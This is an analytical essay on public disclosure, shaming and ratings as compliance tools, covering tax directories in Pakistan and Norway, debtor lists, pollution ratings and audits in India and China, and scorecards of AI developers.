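The successful honours were also within the recipient's own control. A mother could earn the green bracelet by taking her child to the clinic, and a Pakistani company just below the cutoff had a good chance of earning a card by paying more tax. A shopkeeper in Dhaka could pay and still get no card because his neighbours had not. Lotteries share this weakness, because nearly everyone who complies wins nothing.

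The bracelet was good evidence that parents had taken their child to be vaccinated, because the nurse who handed it over had just given the vaccine. Pakistan's card was good evidence that a company had paid a large sum in tax, but it didn't show whether that was all the company owed.

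## Publishing everyone's record and naming those who fail

Pakistan's honour card went to 400 taxpayers a year and revealed nothing about anyone else. An authority that wants to pressure all taxpayers can publish everyone's record or only the names of those who fail to comply.

When a tax authority publishes everyone's record, readers can work out how many people paid and how much, so they learn what the typical taxpayer does. If it publishes only a list of 5,000 defaulters, they can't tell whether these are 2 per cent of taxpayers or half of them, and they may overestimate the share because they see only failures.

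The two policies also affect different kinds of compliance. A tax office can name someone for an unpaid debt only if it already knows about the debt, so shaming may speed up payment but gives nobody a reason to declare hidden income. Publishing everyone's record lets neighbours compare the tax someone paid with the house they live in, which could lead people to report their income more honestly without extra audits.

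### Pakistan's tax directory

In late 2012, Pakistani journalists reported that about 66 per cent of the country's members of parliament, including 34 of the 55 federal ministers, had not filed a tax return for the latest year. About 20 per cent of members didn't have a tax number. The tax ombudsman ordered the government to disclose what every holder of public office paid. The main opposition party promised to publish every taxpayer's payments and won the May 2013 election. The first directory of payments covered the tax year that began in July 2012. Returns for that year were not due until December 2013, so people knew when they filed that their payments would become public.

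Each year the government published a directory of MPs and another of all taxpayers, as searchable files that anyone could download. The taxpayer directory gave each taxpayer's name, identifying number and income tax paid. Few people know anyone else's number, so readers usually had to search by name.

Many Pakistanis share their full name with thousands of others, because surnames usually change from one generation to the next. The name Muhammad Aslam appeared 15,598 times in four years of directories and filled more than 60 pages in a typical year, so a neighbour could hardly tell which entry belonged to the Muhammad Aslam they knew. But about 35 per cent of taxpayers had names that appeared fewer than ten times over the four years, and anyone who knew them could find them easily.

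To measure the effect of exposure on self-employed people, Slemrod and colleagues calculated how much the tax paid by those with rare names changed after the directory began, and subtracted the change among those whose names appeared more than 40 times. Names reflect parents' education and ethnicity, but comparing each person with their own past removes any such difference that stays constant. As with the honour card, they ran a placebo test on data from before 2012.

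| Times the name appears in four years | Extra tax paid after the directory (log points) | Placebo test (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| Up to 20 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Up to 30 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Up to 40 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

The researchers describe the placebo results as trivial or insignificant. The last three, with standard errors of about 0.6, are actually slightly too large to attribute to chance, but they are far smaller than the main effect of about 9 log points. In a finer breakdown, the effect shrank steadily as names became more common and was indistinguishable from zero once a name appeared about 300 times. Another explanation would have to account for this gradual decline as well as the timing.

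The number of filers with rare names also rose, by 1 to 2 log points more than the number with common names. This is probably an underestimate, because each new filer makes his name look more common. When the researchers counted names in the years before the directory, the estimate rose to 4 or 5 per cent. Overall, they estimate that the self-employed paid an extra 29.2 billion rupees over the four years, about 7 per cent of their income tax.

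### Members of parliament and wage-earners

If people with rare names paid more tax because others could find them, a rare name should make no difference for MPs, because voters know who their MP is and the MPs' directory also lists constituencies. Slemrod and colleagues found no significant relationship between how rare an MP's name was and how much tax the MP paid. This supports their explanation only weakly, because there were just 1,174 MPs and about a third of them had filed returns before the directory began.

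MPs as a group responded far more than other taxpayers. *Pecuniary and Non-Pecuniary Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Slemrod, Ur Rehman and Waseem, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that their tax payments rose by more than 40 log points and that the share filing a return rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90. Journalists and voters were watching MPs. MPs also had to declare their 2011 tax to the election commission when they stood for office, so some of the improvement may have started before the directory was published.

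If the directory had backfired and people with common names had paid less, the comparison of names would make people with rare names seem to have improved even if they paid no more. The researchers therefore also compared self-employed people with wage-earners, who have little opportunity to cheat. Self-employed people's payments had been falling relative to wage-earners' for years. In 2012 they rose relative to wage-earners', even among people with common names, and then the decline resumed more slowly. This suggests that the directory did not backfire, assuming the earlier decline would otherwise have continued at the same pace.

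The directory may have worked by raising p, the chance of detection, rather than by shaming taxpayers, since a neighbour who sees a tiny payment listed for the owner of a large house can report him to the tax office. The 2019 version has some evidence of social pressure. People who had paid little gradually caught up in neighbourhoods classified as more compliant using demographic data. This resembles the Dhaka result, where exposure worked only in markets with a fair number of payers. However, the neighbourhood analysis is missing from the main text of the 2020 version.

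### Norway, Japan and Australia

Norwegians have been able to look up one another's tax records since at least the mid-nineteenth century. Until autumn 2001, they had to visit the local tax office or city hall, where a book listing everyone's income, wealth and tax was available for three weeks a year. Then a national newspaper put the records online, and its competitors soon followed.

In some places, the records had already circulated widely on paper because football clubs and community bands sold copies of the local tax list door to door to raise money. Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen (2015), in *Taxes on the Internet*, used these places as a comparison group, since putting the records online made less difference there. They found that business owners' reported incomes rose by about 3 per cent more in places where the internet had greatly increased access.

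The working-paper version, Slemrod, Thoresen and Bø (2013), gives the figures behind this estimate. Business owners' reported incomes grew by 18.4 per cent in the 106 municipalities that had no paper catalogues and by 16.1 per cent in the 31 that did, while wage-earners' incomes grew by about 20 per cent in both groups. The result depends on comparing municipalities with and without catalogues, because a simpler comparison of business owners with wage-earners found no effect. Norway went into recession in 2001, which may have hurt business owners more than wage-earners and hidden any improvement in their honesty.

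Pakistan's larger effect is unsurprising because its self-employed people probably had much more hidden income to declare. Their records had also been secret before 2012, whereas Norway only made it easier to find records that were already public.

Japan and Australia had less success. Japan published a company's taxable income only if it exceeded 40 million yen. Makoto Hasegawa and colleagues found that unusually many taxpayers reported income just under the disclosure threshold. People in Japan used the name "39 companies" for firms that stayed below 40 million yen so that business partners would not see how profitable they were and demand better terms. Australia's disclosure law covers only large companies, and Jeffrey Hoopes, Leslie Robinson and Joel Slemrod (2018) found that some businesses there also took steps to stay off the list. According to the 2019 paper on Pakistan, neither study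 found evidence that disclosure improved compliance.

The thresholds explain part of the difference. A Japanese company could keep its affairs private by declaring income below the threshold, so disclosure could encourage underreporting. A Norwegian business owner who declared less would still appear in the records, with a figure his neighbours might find suspicious.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the type of taxpayer. Disclosure worked in Norway and Pakistan among business owners and self-employed people, who can hide income easily. In Pakistan, though, the effect disappeared as taxable income approached 400,000 rupees a year, a level at which earlier research had found little evasion. Large companies may also avoid tax legally, so a reader cannot tell from a low tax bill whether a company has broken the law.

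### Privacy and envy

A tax directory also shows readers who is rich. Norwegians complained that children were bullying classmates over their parents' incomes, and burglars were reportedly caught carrying tax lists. From 2011, people had to log in with a personal code to search the records. This may deter burglars, but it does little to stop curious colleagues. About 709,000 people in a country of 5 million still made 13 million searches in 2011.

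Publication is also hard to undo. In 2008, the Italian tax authorities put all 38.5 million tax returns for 2005 online and took them down after widespread protests. By then, people had downloaded many of the records and were selling copies on disk.

Publishing tax payments in Pakistan could put wealthy people in danger or lead relatives to ask them for money. Someone with a rare name also lost far more privacy than someone with the same income and a common name, such as Muhammad Aslam. A government could reduce the danger by publishing only whether each person had filed, but neighbours would then be unable to compare a person's tax payment with their house and car.

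Ricardo Perez-Truglia's 2020 study of Norway, *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, suggests that publication also affects people who report their income honestly. After the records went online and people could see how their incomes compared, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. Some of this may come from richer people enjoying the comparison, but making poorer people less happy is a drawback of the policy even if it catches tax cheats.

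These drawbacks have to be weighed against the extra revenue, which Bø and her colleagues roughly estimated at 0.1 per cent of Norway's tax revenue, excluding tax on oil. The case for a directory is stronger in Pakistan, where the gain was larger and the tax office had fewer other ways to find hidden income.

### Naming people who owe tax

A shaming list exposes fewer people than publishing everyone's record. By 2015, twenty-three American states were publishing the names and addresses of tax debtors online. Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015), in *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, wrote to 34,334 people on the lists of Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin who owed between $250 and $150,000. Every letter named the recipient and nine other debtors from the area and explained how to search the state's list. Some letters also said that no other household in the area had received one, while others said that nearby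 households had.

Telling people with the smallest debts, up to 2,273 dollars, that their neighbours had received letters made them more likely to leave the list within ten weeks. The share who left rose by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 10 per cent. Most people leave the list by paying in full or starting a payment plan. The same message had no detectable effect on people with larger debts.

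Perez-Truglia and Troiano explain this pattern by arguing that the shame of being listed doesn't grow in proportion to the debt. Someone for whom getting off the list is worth 500 dollars will pay a debt of 250 dollars but not one of 150,000. The pattern supports this, but the debt groups also differed by state. Everyone in the smallest-debt group lived in Kentucky, because Kansas listed only debts above 2,500 dollars and Wisconsin only those above 5,000.

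Reminding people of the interest rate raised payment by 0.7 points, regardless of how much they owed. This makes sense because interest, unlike shame, grows with the size of the debt. Telling people about neighbours with larger debts made no difference.

These results do not measure the effect of having a list, because everyone in the experiment was already on one. The debtors in Kentucky had owed money for an average of 2.7 years. People who would pay to avoid being named had probably paid before the letters went out.

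Slovenia offers a better test. In 2012, it passed a law to publish, from 2013, the name of anyone who owed more than 5,000 euros in tax for over 90 days. The law gave four months' warning. Dwenger and Treber (2018), in *Shaming for Tax Enforcement*, calculated how often each taxpayer would have been named in the past under the same rules, and compared those who would have been named often with those who seldom would. During the four months, the threat of being named led companies to cut their tax debts by 8.5 per cent and self-employed people to cut theirs by 5 per cent.

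The fall in companies' debts brought in about 23 million euros. It was larger for firms that sell to consumers and for those that depend on the domestic market, which is consistent with fear for their reputation. Companies that owed just over 5,000 euros also reduced their debts more than those that owed just under, so a general improvement in business conditions is an unlikely explanation.

Publishing the names achieved much less. The companies on the first list cut their debts by another 3.2 per cent, worth about 2.1 million euros, and the effect soon faded. Of the taxpayers on the second list, 96 per cent had been on the first. Dwenger and Treber found that many of those on the second list were short of money, so they could not have paid even if they felt ashamed.

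For these taxpayers, a shaming list punishes them for being poor or badly in debt. It may even make payment less likely if suppliers stop giving a struggling firm credit. Since most of the benefit came from the threat, an authority could give debtors a few months' notice and leave out anyone who agrees to a realistic payment plan. Debtors in the three American states could get off the list by starting a plan for the full amount and paying the first instalment.

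### When a list makes failure look normal

Slovenians who had always paid on time continued to do so after the lists appeared. Landlords in Kampala, Uganda's capital, reacted differently. Owners there paid the annual property tax on only 10 or 11 per cent of properties between 2019 and 2021. In *No shame in my name*, Manwaring and Regan (2024) give fuller results from their two Ugandan experiments with about 70,000 owners. In June 2020, they sent text messages telling some owners that the city would name those who didn't pay, and others that it would honour those who did. In December, they sent owners the names of people who had or had not paid.

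| Change in the share of owners paying | Naming those who don't pay | Honouring those who pay |
|---|---|---|
| Owners told that they themselves might appear | +17% | −16% |
| Owners sent other people's names | −21% | −19% |

These are proportional changes. If one in ten owners would otherwise pay, a rise of 17 per cent is less than 2 percentage points.

The first row fits their view that owners did not want to be known as landlords. Paying kept an owner from being named as a defaulter, but it could also get him named among the honoured. If owners had mainly wanted to be admired for paying, the promise of an honour should have made them more likely to pay.

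The second row shows the harm from spreading the information. Owners had overestimated how many others paid, and both kinds of list lowered their estimates. Even the list of people who had paid did so, perhaps because owners had expected to see more names. Manwaring and Regan conclude that the harm from sending out defaulters' names cancelled the gain from threatening to name them. The enforcement reminders worked about twice as well as the threat, without revealing how few people paid.

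Pakistan also had widespread evasion, but its directory did not have this effect. One possible reason is that Pakistanis had to look up the records themselves, and those who did may have been more interested in a particular neighbour than in the compliance rate, whereas in Kampala the researchers sent names straight to people's phones. Where few people comply, an authority could threaten to publish names without sending the list to everyone, but the threat would lose its force if nobody ever saw a name.

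### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publicity about a few offenders can also persuade other firms to comply. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose fines for breaking safety rules exceeded a set amount. Matthew Johnson used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). Workplaces with fines just above and just below it should be much alike except for the publicity, so he could compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces in the two cases.

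Those workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries after a press release. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. An inspection mainly affects the site inspected, whereas managers at many sites can read about a competitor's fine.

OSHA could issue a press release only after it had inspected a workplace and found violations. A manager who reads one may also be more afraid of an inspector's visit than of bad publicity. The figure of 210 is therefore an estimate of how much publicity can add to an inspection that has already taken place. It is weak evidence about the effect of publicity without inspections, such as a failing grade for an AI company based on the company's own documents.

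## Ratings, and rewarded reports that nobody can check

OSHA could publicise a fine because an inspector had already visited the workplace. An authority that wants to rate every firm needs information about all of them, and if it has few inspectors, most of that information must come from the firms themselves. Economists have a well-known argument that good firms will volunteer theirs and the rest will then have to follow.

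### Why silence should look bad

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, because buyers will take silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose restaurants have hygiene scores spread evenly from 1 to 5, and each can display its score or leave its window empty. Restaurants with a 5 display it. An empty window then means a score between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so restaurants with a 3 or a 4 do better by displaying theirs. Now an empty window means a 1 or a 2, so restaurants with a 2 display theirs as well. Only restaurants with a 1 leave their windows empty, and diners can infer their score.

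If disclosure always unravelled like this, an authority could get every firm's record without requiring anyone to publish it. But the argument needs four things to be true:

- Claims are verifiable, so a restaurant with a 2 can't put a 5 in its window.
- Disclosure is cheap.
- The audience is attentive enough to notice an empty window and work out what it means.
- The audience knows that the firm has the information.

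Even a moderate cost of disclosure keeps some firms silent. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, customers pay for the quality they expect, and proving quality costs 0.1. If firms below some cutoff x stay silent, customers expect x/2 from them. A firm at the cutoff earns x − 0.1 by disclosing and x/2 by staying silent, which are equal when x is 0.2. The worst fifth of firms therefore stay silent, and doubling the cost doubles that share. The cost can be a laboratory fee or, as for Japan's "39 companies", the tougher terms that business partners might demand.

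Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms can withhold bad results when outsiders can't tell whether they have any information to disclose. Suppose half of all firms have a test result and the other half have none. Customers who hear nothing must allow for both possibilities, so they don't assume the worst. If quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, firms with results below about 0.41 don't disclose them. Even if 90 per cent of firms have a result, those with results below about 0.24 stay silent, because customers can't distinguish them from the 10 per cent that have none.

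Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested in the laboratory whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. One player, the reporter, saw a secret number and could show it to a second player, the guesser, or say nothing, but could not lie. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and reporters earned more when the guesses were high. Reporters showed high numbers and often withheld low ones. They earned more by withholding low numbers because many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. In another of the researchers' experiments, reporters had to give the number truthfully but could write it as a long sum. They made their reports needlessly complex more than half the time, and the guessers made mistakes that benefited the reporters.

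A bank deciding on a loan would read a firm's report more carefully than these players did, since they had little at stake, though most customers would probably be less careful.

### When firms can lie

The restaurant example falls apart if anyone can print a 5. A simple model shows what recognition does when reports may be false. A firm can comply and say so, say so without complying, or stay silent:

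- Complying and reporting it earns R − c, where R is the value of the recognition and c is the cost of complying.
- A false report earns (1 − p)R − pF, where p is the chance that the authority detects it and F is the penalty.
- Silence earns 0.

A firm prefers honest compliance to lying only when

c ≤ p(R + F)

Its c must also be no higher than R, or it would do better to stay silent. Liars receive the same recognition as honest firms unless someone catches them, so only the fraction p of R rewards honesty. A firm can expect the rest just for making the claim, whether or not it is true.

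Suppose that c is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that F is 4.

| Detection rate (p) | Value of recognition (R) | Comply honestly | Report falsely | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without recognition, no firm complies or lies about complying. A reward of 0.2 gets a fifth of firms to comply and is too small to be worth lying for. Raising the reward to 1 gets only another 5 per cent of firms to comply and leads all the others to lie. An authority that judged the scheme by counting reports would think that compliance had risen from 20 to 100 per cent.

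Better detection increases compliance far more. When firms gain on average from lying, raising the detection rate p by one percentage point increases honest compliance as much as raising the reward R from 1 to 2. At a detection rate of 0.20, a false report earns nothing on average, so every firm complies. With p at 0.05 and R at 1, the penalty would have to rise from 4 to 19 to have the same effect.

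These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out several things that matter. Many people dislike lying even when they would get away with it, so there would be fewer false reports than in the table. On the other hand, the model holds p constant, whereas an authority that can afford only a fixed number of audits will check a smaller share of reports as more firms report.

The model also treats R as fixed, but an audience that suspects false reports will value each report less. Suppose recognition is worth 1 when everyone believes it, and falls in proportion to the share of reports that are false. With p at 0.05, R then settles at about 0.2 and about 21 per cent of firms comply, so honest firms get roughly a fifth of the credit they deserve. A gullible audience would give them more credit, but would give the same amount to firms that file false reports.

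### Ratings based on measurements

Some environmental authorities have rated firms on measured pollution, which is harder to fake than a firm's description of its own efforts. Indonesia began rating factories in 1995 under its PROPER programme. The government rated a factory gold or green if it did more than the law required, blue if it complied, and red or black if it didn't. It first honoured the few factories that had earned green and gave the rest about six months to improve before it published their colours.

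Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah compared rated factories with a control group and estimated in 2007 that two standard measures of organic pollution in waste water fell by about 32 per cent. Factories with poor records responded most. The government did not choose the rated factories at random, so the estimate depends on how comparable the control group was. India's Green Rating Project, which graded the country's largest pulp and paper plants, also seems to have reduced pollution at dirty plants but not at cleaner ones.

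A better test became possible in June 2017, when the Pollution Control Board of Maharashtra, India's most industrialised state, began rating large plants' air pollution from one to five stars and publishing the results online. According to the International Growth Centre's *Star power*, the Board already collected smokestack readings that most people could not interpret, and the stars made them easy to understand. EPIC India's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation*, a summary of the pilot by a University of Chicago research centre, calls the scheme India's first to impose ratings based on government tests that could support legal action.

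AEA RCT Registry's *Clearing the Air* (2017) describes the trial's original design. Of the first 198 plants, the researchers assigned 79 to have their stars published, 40 to receive them privately and 79 to receive no rating. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of publicity from that of managers learning how dirty their plants are. The Dhaka experiment didn't allow this comparison because every firm there received its own record. The researchers also planned to measure whether publicity led the Board to inspect more or to rely on public pressure instead.

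The trial later expanded from 79 plants to 269, according to the International Growth Centre's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* gives a sample of 700, about half of them publicly rated, but J-PAL still lists the results as forthcoming. *Strengthening Environmental Regulations Through Transparency* (Sudarshan, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 400 plants enrolled, but gives no estimate of the effect on pollution.

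Odisha started its own star ratings in 2018, before the Maharashtra trial was due to end, and Jharkhand followed in 2019. The spread of the scheme shows that regulators liked it, but it isn't evidence that the scheme reduces pollution.

It is also unclear who controls the measurements. The summary of the pilot describes government tests, but Sudarshan and colleagues say that the ratings use data from continuous monitors. A plant could more easily tamper with a monitor on its own premises than with a sample an inspector has collected.

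### Rating cities on what they publish

An experiment in China tested a different kind of rating, which graded cities on whether they published information, regardless of whether it was good or bad. Chinese cities must disclose factory emissions, inspections, responses to complaints and environmental impact assessments, but many publish only part of this. Since 2009, the environmental group IPE has scored cities out of 100 on how much of the required information appears on their websites.

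For *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality*, Liu, Buntaine and colleagues (2025) worked with IPE to add 50 cities to the scheme. They paired cities with similar starting scores and chose one city from each pair at random. IPE published the scores of those 25 cities and presented them at an event that television and newspapers covered. It scored the other 25 in secret.

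Publication raised a city's score by about seven points in the first year. Over the next five years, heavily polluting factories in the rated cities broke emission limits 37 per cent less often than those in the other cities, which is about six fewer violations per city each month. Local inspections rose by about 90 per cent, and air pollution was 8 to 10 per cent lower. The air quality readings came from a national monitoring network, so they are better evidence than anything the cities published about themselves.

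These are large effects for a seven-point rise in disclosure. Liu and colleagues think the extra information exposed cities to more scrutiny from residents, campaigners and the central government. But officials in a national ranking may also have begun to worry about pollution itself, whatever they put on their websites. Random assignment shows that the rating caused the improvement, but not how much of the improvement came through disclosure.

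The researchers chose cities they expected to respond, which had relatively high revenue and depended less on large firms and central government money. They also say the result may apply only where the public and higher levels of government want to hold local officials to account. A Chinese mayor with a bad score has superiors who can act on it, whereas a private firm that scores badly for disclosure may have nobody above it who cares. Outsiders may also have no equivalent of the national monitoring stations with which to check whether the firm's conduct has improved.

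### Auditors who work for the firms they audit

Authorities that can't measure everything themselves often require firms to hire an outside auditor. Since 1996, the western Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, which is also standard in financial accounting.

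To safeguard its audits, Gujarat barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the Board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants, auditors and officials all told researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the Board barely used them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half the plants, they changed the system in four ways:

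1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant had no say in the price.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

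Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone would check.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: engineers | New system: auditors | New system: engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just under the limit, airborne particles | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

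(The first row combines several of the researchers' estimates, so it is approximate. "Just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.)

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29 per cent of all readings as within the limit, or roughly two-thirds of the readings that were actually over it. The worst results were for airborne particles, where auditors passed 93 per cent of plants but the engineers found only 41 per cent within the limit. A public star rating based on those audits would have given an undeserved clean record to about half the plants in the state's sample.

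The auditors most often reported readings just below the limit, while the engineers' readings at the same plants were widely spread. This suggests that the plants weren't aiming for that range to save money on filters. Some plants may have run more cleanly on audit days, since they knew the dates in advance. But that can't explain most of the gap between the auditors' and engineers' readings, because plants under the new system also knew the dates, and their gap was only about a fifth as large.

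Prices also suggest that many auditors never took all the measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. An auditor who had agreed on the result in advance could skip the sampling and charge less than an honest competitor.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Higher pay alone is also unlikely to explain it, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. They introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one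 contributed, but they have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped in the second year.

Plants responded to the better audits by polluting less. When the researchers surveyed plants about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

This was a response to enforcement rather than publicity. The reports went to the Board, which reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten during the year before the experiment. An authority that never punishes anyone could copy the audit reform and get accurate reports on its plants without changing their behaviour. It could at least publish credible ratings, but the experiment did not test what effect they would have.

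An authority with few inspectors can check the auditors instead of the plants, which is much of the appeal. Gujarat's Board regulates about 20,000 plants, but the 473 in the experiment used only a few dozen audit firms. If the authority repeats one measurement in five, an auditor who submits ten has an 89 per cent chance of being checked at least once. One false reading also casts doubt on his reports about every other plant, so he has more to lose than a plant that lies about itself.

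Gujarat used this evidence to reform its audit system in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new rules assign auditors at random, stop plants and auditors from negotiating fees, and require random checks by independent technical staff.

### Publishing only the good results

A firm can mislead people without making a false statement by choosing which true results to publish. Suppose a plant exceeds its pollution limit on half of all days. If it measures its emissions on three random days and publishes only the best reading, it has a seven in eight chance of showing a pass. An auditor who checks the published reading will find it correct. In the model of false reports, p is then close to zero however many published claims the authority checks, because the deception lies in the readings the plant left out.

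To detect this, an auditor needs a list of every test the firm ran. It is easier to prevent selection by deciding in advance what the firm must measure and when. Gujarat's rules fixed the number of visits, the pollutants and the format of the report, so a plant could not drop the pollutant on which it did worst. Plants could still avoid the audit altogether. In the first year of the experiment, more than a quarter submitted no report, although the law allowed the Board to close them for it. Some said that the rules didn't apply to them, and some had shut down or changed their products, so even under these rules a missing report was not clear evidence of high pollution.

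Firms can also publish a lot while saying little that anyone could test. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the safety sections in the documents accompanying 500 widely downloaded AI models often warn of harmful output without describing any tests. A rating that gives a point for having a safety section would reward such a warning as much as a detailed account of how the model failed.

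An authority can respond by asking for more detail, but this makes the reports more expensive to read and mark. It also shows firms exactly which details earn points. A plant that knows its rating depends on dust may spend its whole budget on dust filters and neglect its waste water. Its dust emissions would then fall, and the rating would be accurate about dust, but readers who took it as a guide to the plant's overall pollution would be misled.

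### Reasons not to look for bad news

If testing is voluntary, the obvious remedy for selective disclosure (making firms publish everything they find) gives firms a reason not to test.

Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a firm doesn't know its own. If it tests and publishes the result, its rating will average 0.5. If it doesn't test, and people accept that it doesn't know its quality, they will also rate it at 0.5. Testing therefore costs money without raising the firm's rating on average. If a fall in esteem hurts more than an equal rise pleases, as Butera and colleagues found for individuals, the firm is better off not testing. A manager who already suspects a problem has even more reason to avoid a test that would put it on record.

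When firms can hide bad results, they have an incentive to test, because they can publish the good results and hide the rest. A rule that forces firms to disclose what they know can therefore leave the public with less information by discouraging testing, unless it also requires them to test. Gujarat's rules required both testing and disclosure, since plants could not refuse a measurement and the auditor had to report it to the Board.

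Publishing counts of accidents or defects can also penalise the firms that look hardest for them. Suppose one chemical plant has 10 leaks in a year and finds 9, while another has 20 and finds 5. A public table of reported leaks would rank the second plant above the first. The first plant's manager could improve its rank by repairing the pipes or, more cheaply, by inspecting them less.

An authority can reduce this problem by giving credit for looking. China's city ratings similarly gave points for publishing pollution records, whatever they showed. In the leaks example, the authority could publish how often each plant inspects its pipes alongside the number of leaks it finds, but it would then need to know that the inspections were real.

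Academic journals have tried giving credit before anyone knows the result. Under a system called Registered Reports, a journal accepts a study based on its plan and publishes it even if the experiment finds nothing. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which making failures more visible encourages researchers with high reputations to take on riskier projects. This seems to contradict the idea that publicity makes people avoid bad news.

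The result depends on the assumption in Lukyanov's model that an unpublished failure is worth nothing to the researcher, who has spent time on it and has no paper, so publishing it leaves the researcher better off. A firm that hides a failed safety test, however, keeps its reputation, and publication can only hurt it. Exposing more of a firm's failures would therefore not, by itself, make it more willing to test.

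The timing of the reward may still carry over to firms. An authority could recognise firms that commit to a specified test and to publishing the outcome, and let them keep the honour even if the outcome is bad. A firm would then have less to fear from a bad result, although it would still have to publish it. Someone would have to check that the firm ran the promised test and published the actual result, but that is a narrower task than auditing everything the firm does.

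## Public scorecards of AI developers

Since 2023, academics and campaigners have published scorecards that use scores or grades to compare AI developers on safety or transparency. They cannot inspect a company or force it to answer questions, so they rely on what it has published and what it chooses to tell them. They hope that a poor result will embarrass the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, says in the summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it wants to counter competitive pressure by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

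### Counting what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies tell the public about their main foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models on which other products are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover what happens after its release.

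Each company that agrees to take part has four weeks to file a report that addresses every indicator. If an important company refuses, the team may search its public documents and write the report itself. Two team members then independently mark each indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest by discussion. The company sees its marks before publication and can correct mistakes or disclose more.

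A company earns a point for disclosing information regardless of what it shows, so alarming results from risk tests score the same as reassuring ones. Most of the points also have little to do with safety. Ten indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the developer's safeguards, though several others, such as those on incident reporting and whistleblowers, also bear on safety.

### Grades from a panel of experts

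The Future of Life Institute's scorecard relies on expert judgement instead of a count. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas that matched their expertise, and could weight the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

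| Company | Transparency index 2025, all 100 indicators | Its ten indicators on risks and safeguards | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | – |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 41 | 3 | C (2.01) |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | F (0.47) |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | D+ (1.32) |
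| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | D− (0.87) |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | F (0.33) |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | – |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | – | – | D− (0.88) |

(Wan and colleagues give two totals each for Anthropic and Meta. The table uses the ones that fit their overall average of 40.69. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's totals follow from their joint average and the indicators on which they differ.)

A company can score high on the transparency index while reporting little about safety. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored twice as high as OpenAI overall but earned only 4 of the 10 points for risks and safeguards, compared with OpenAI's 7. Much of Writer's lead came from disclosures about computing power and who uses its model.

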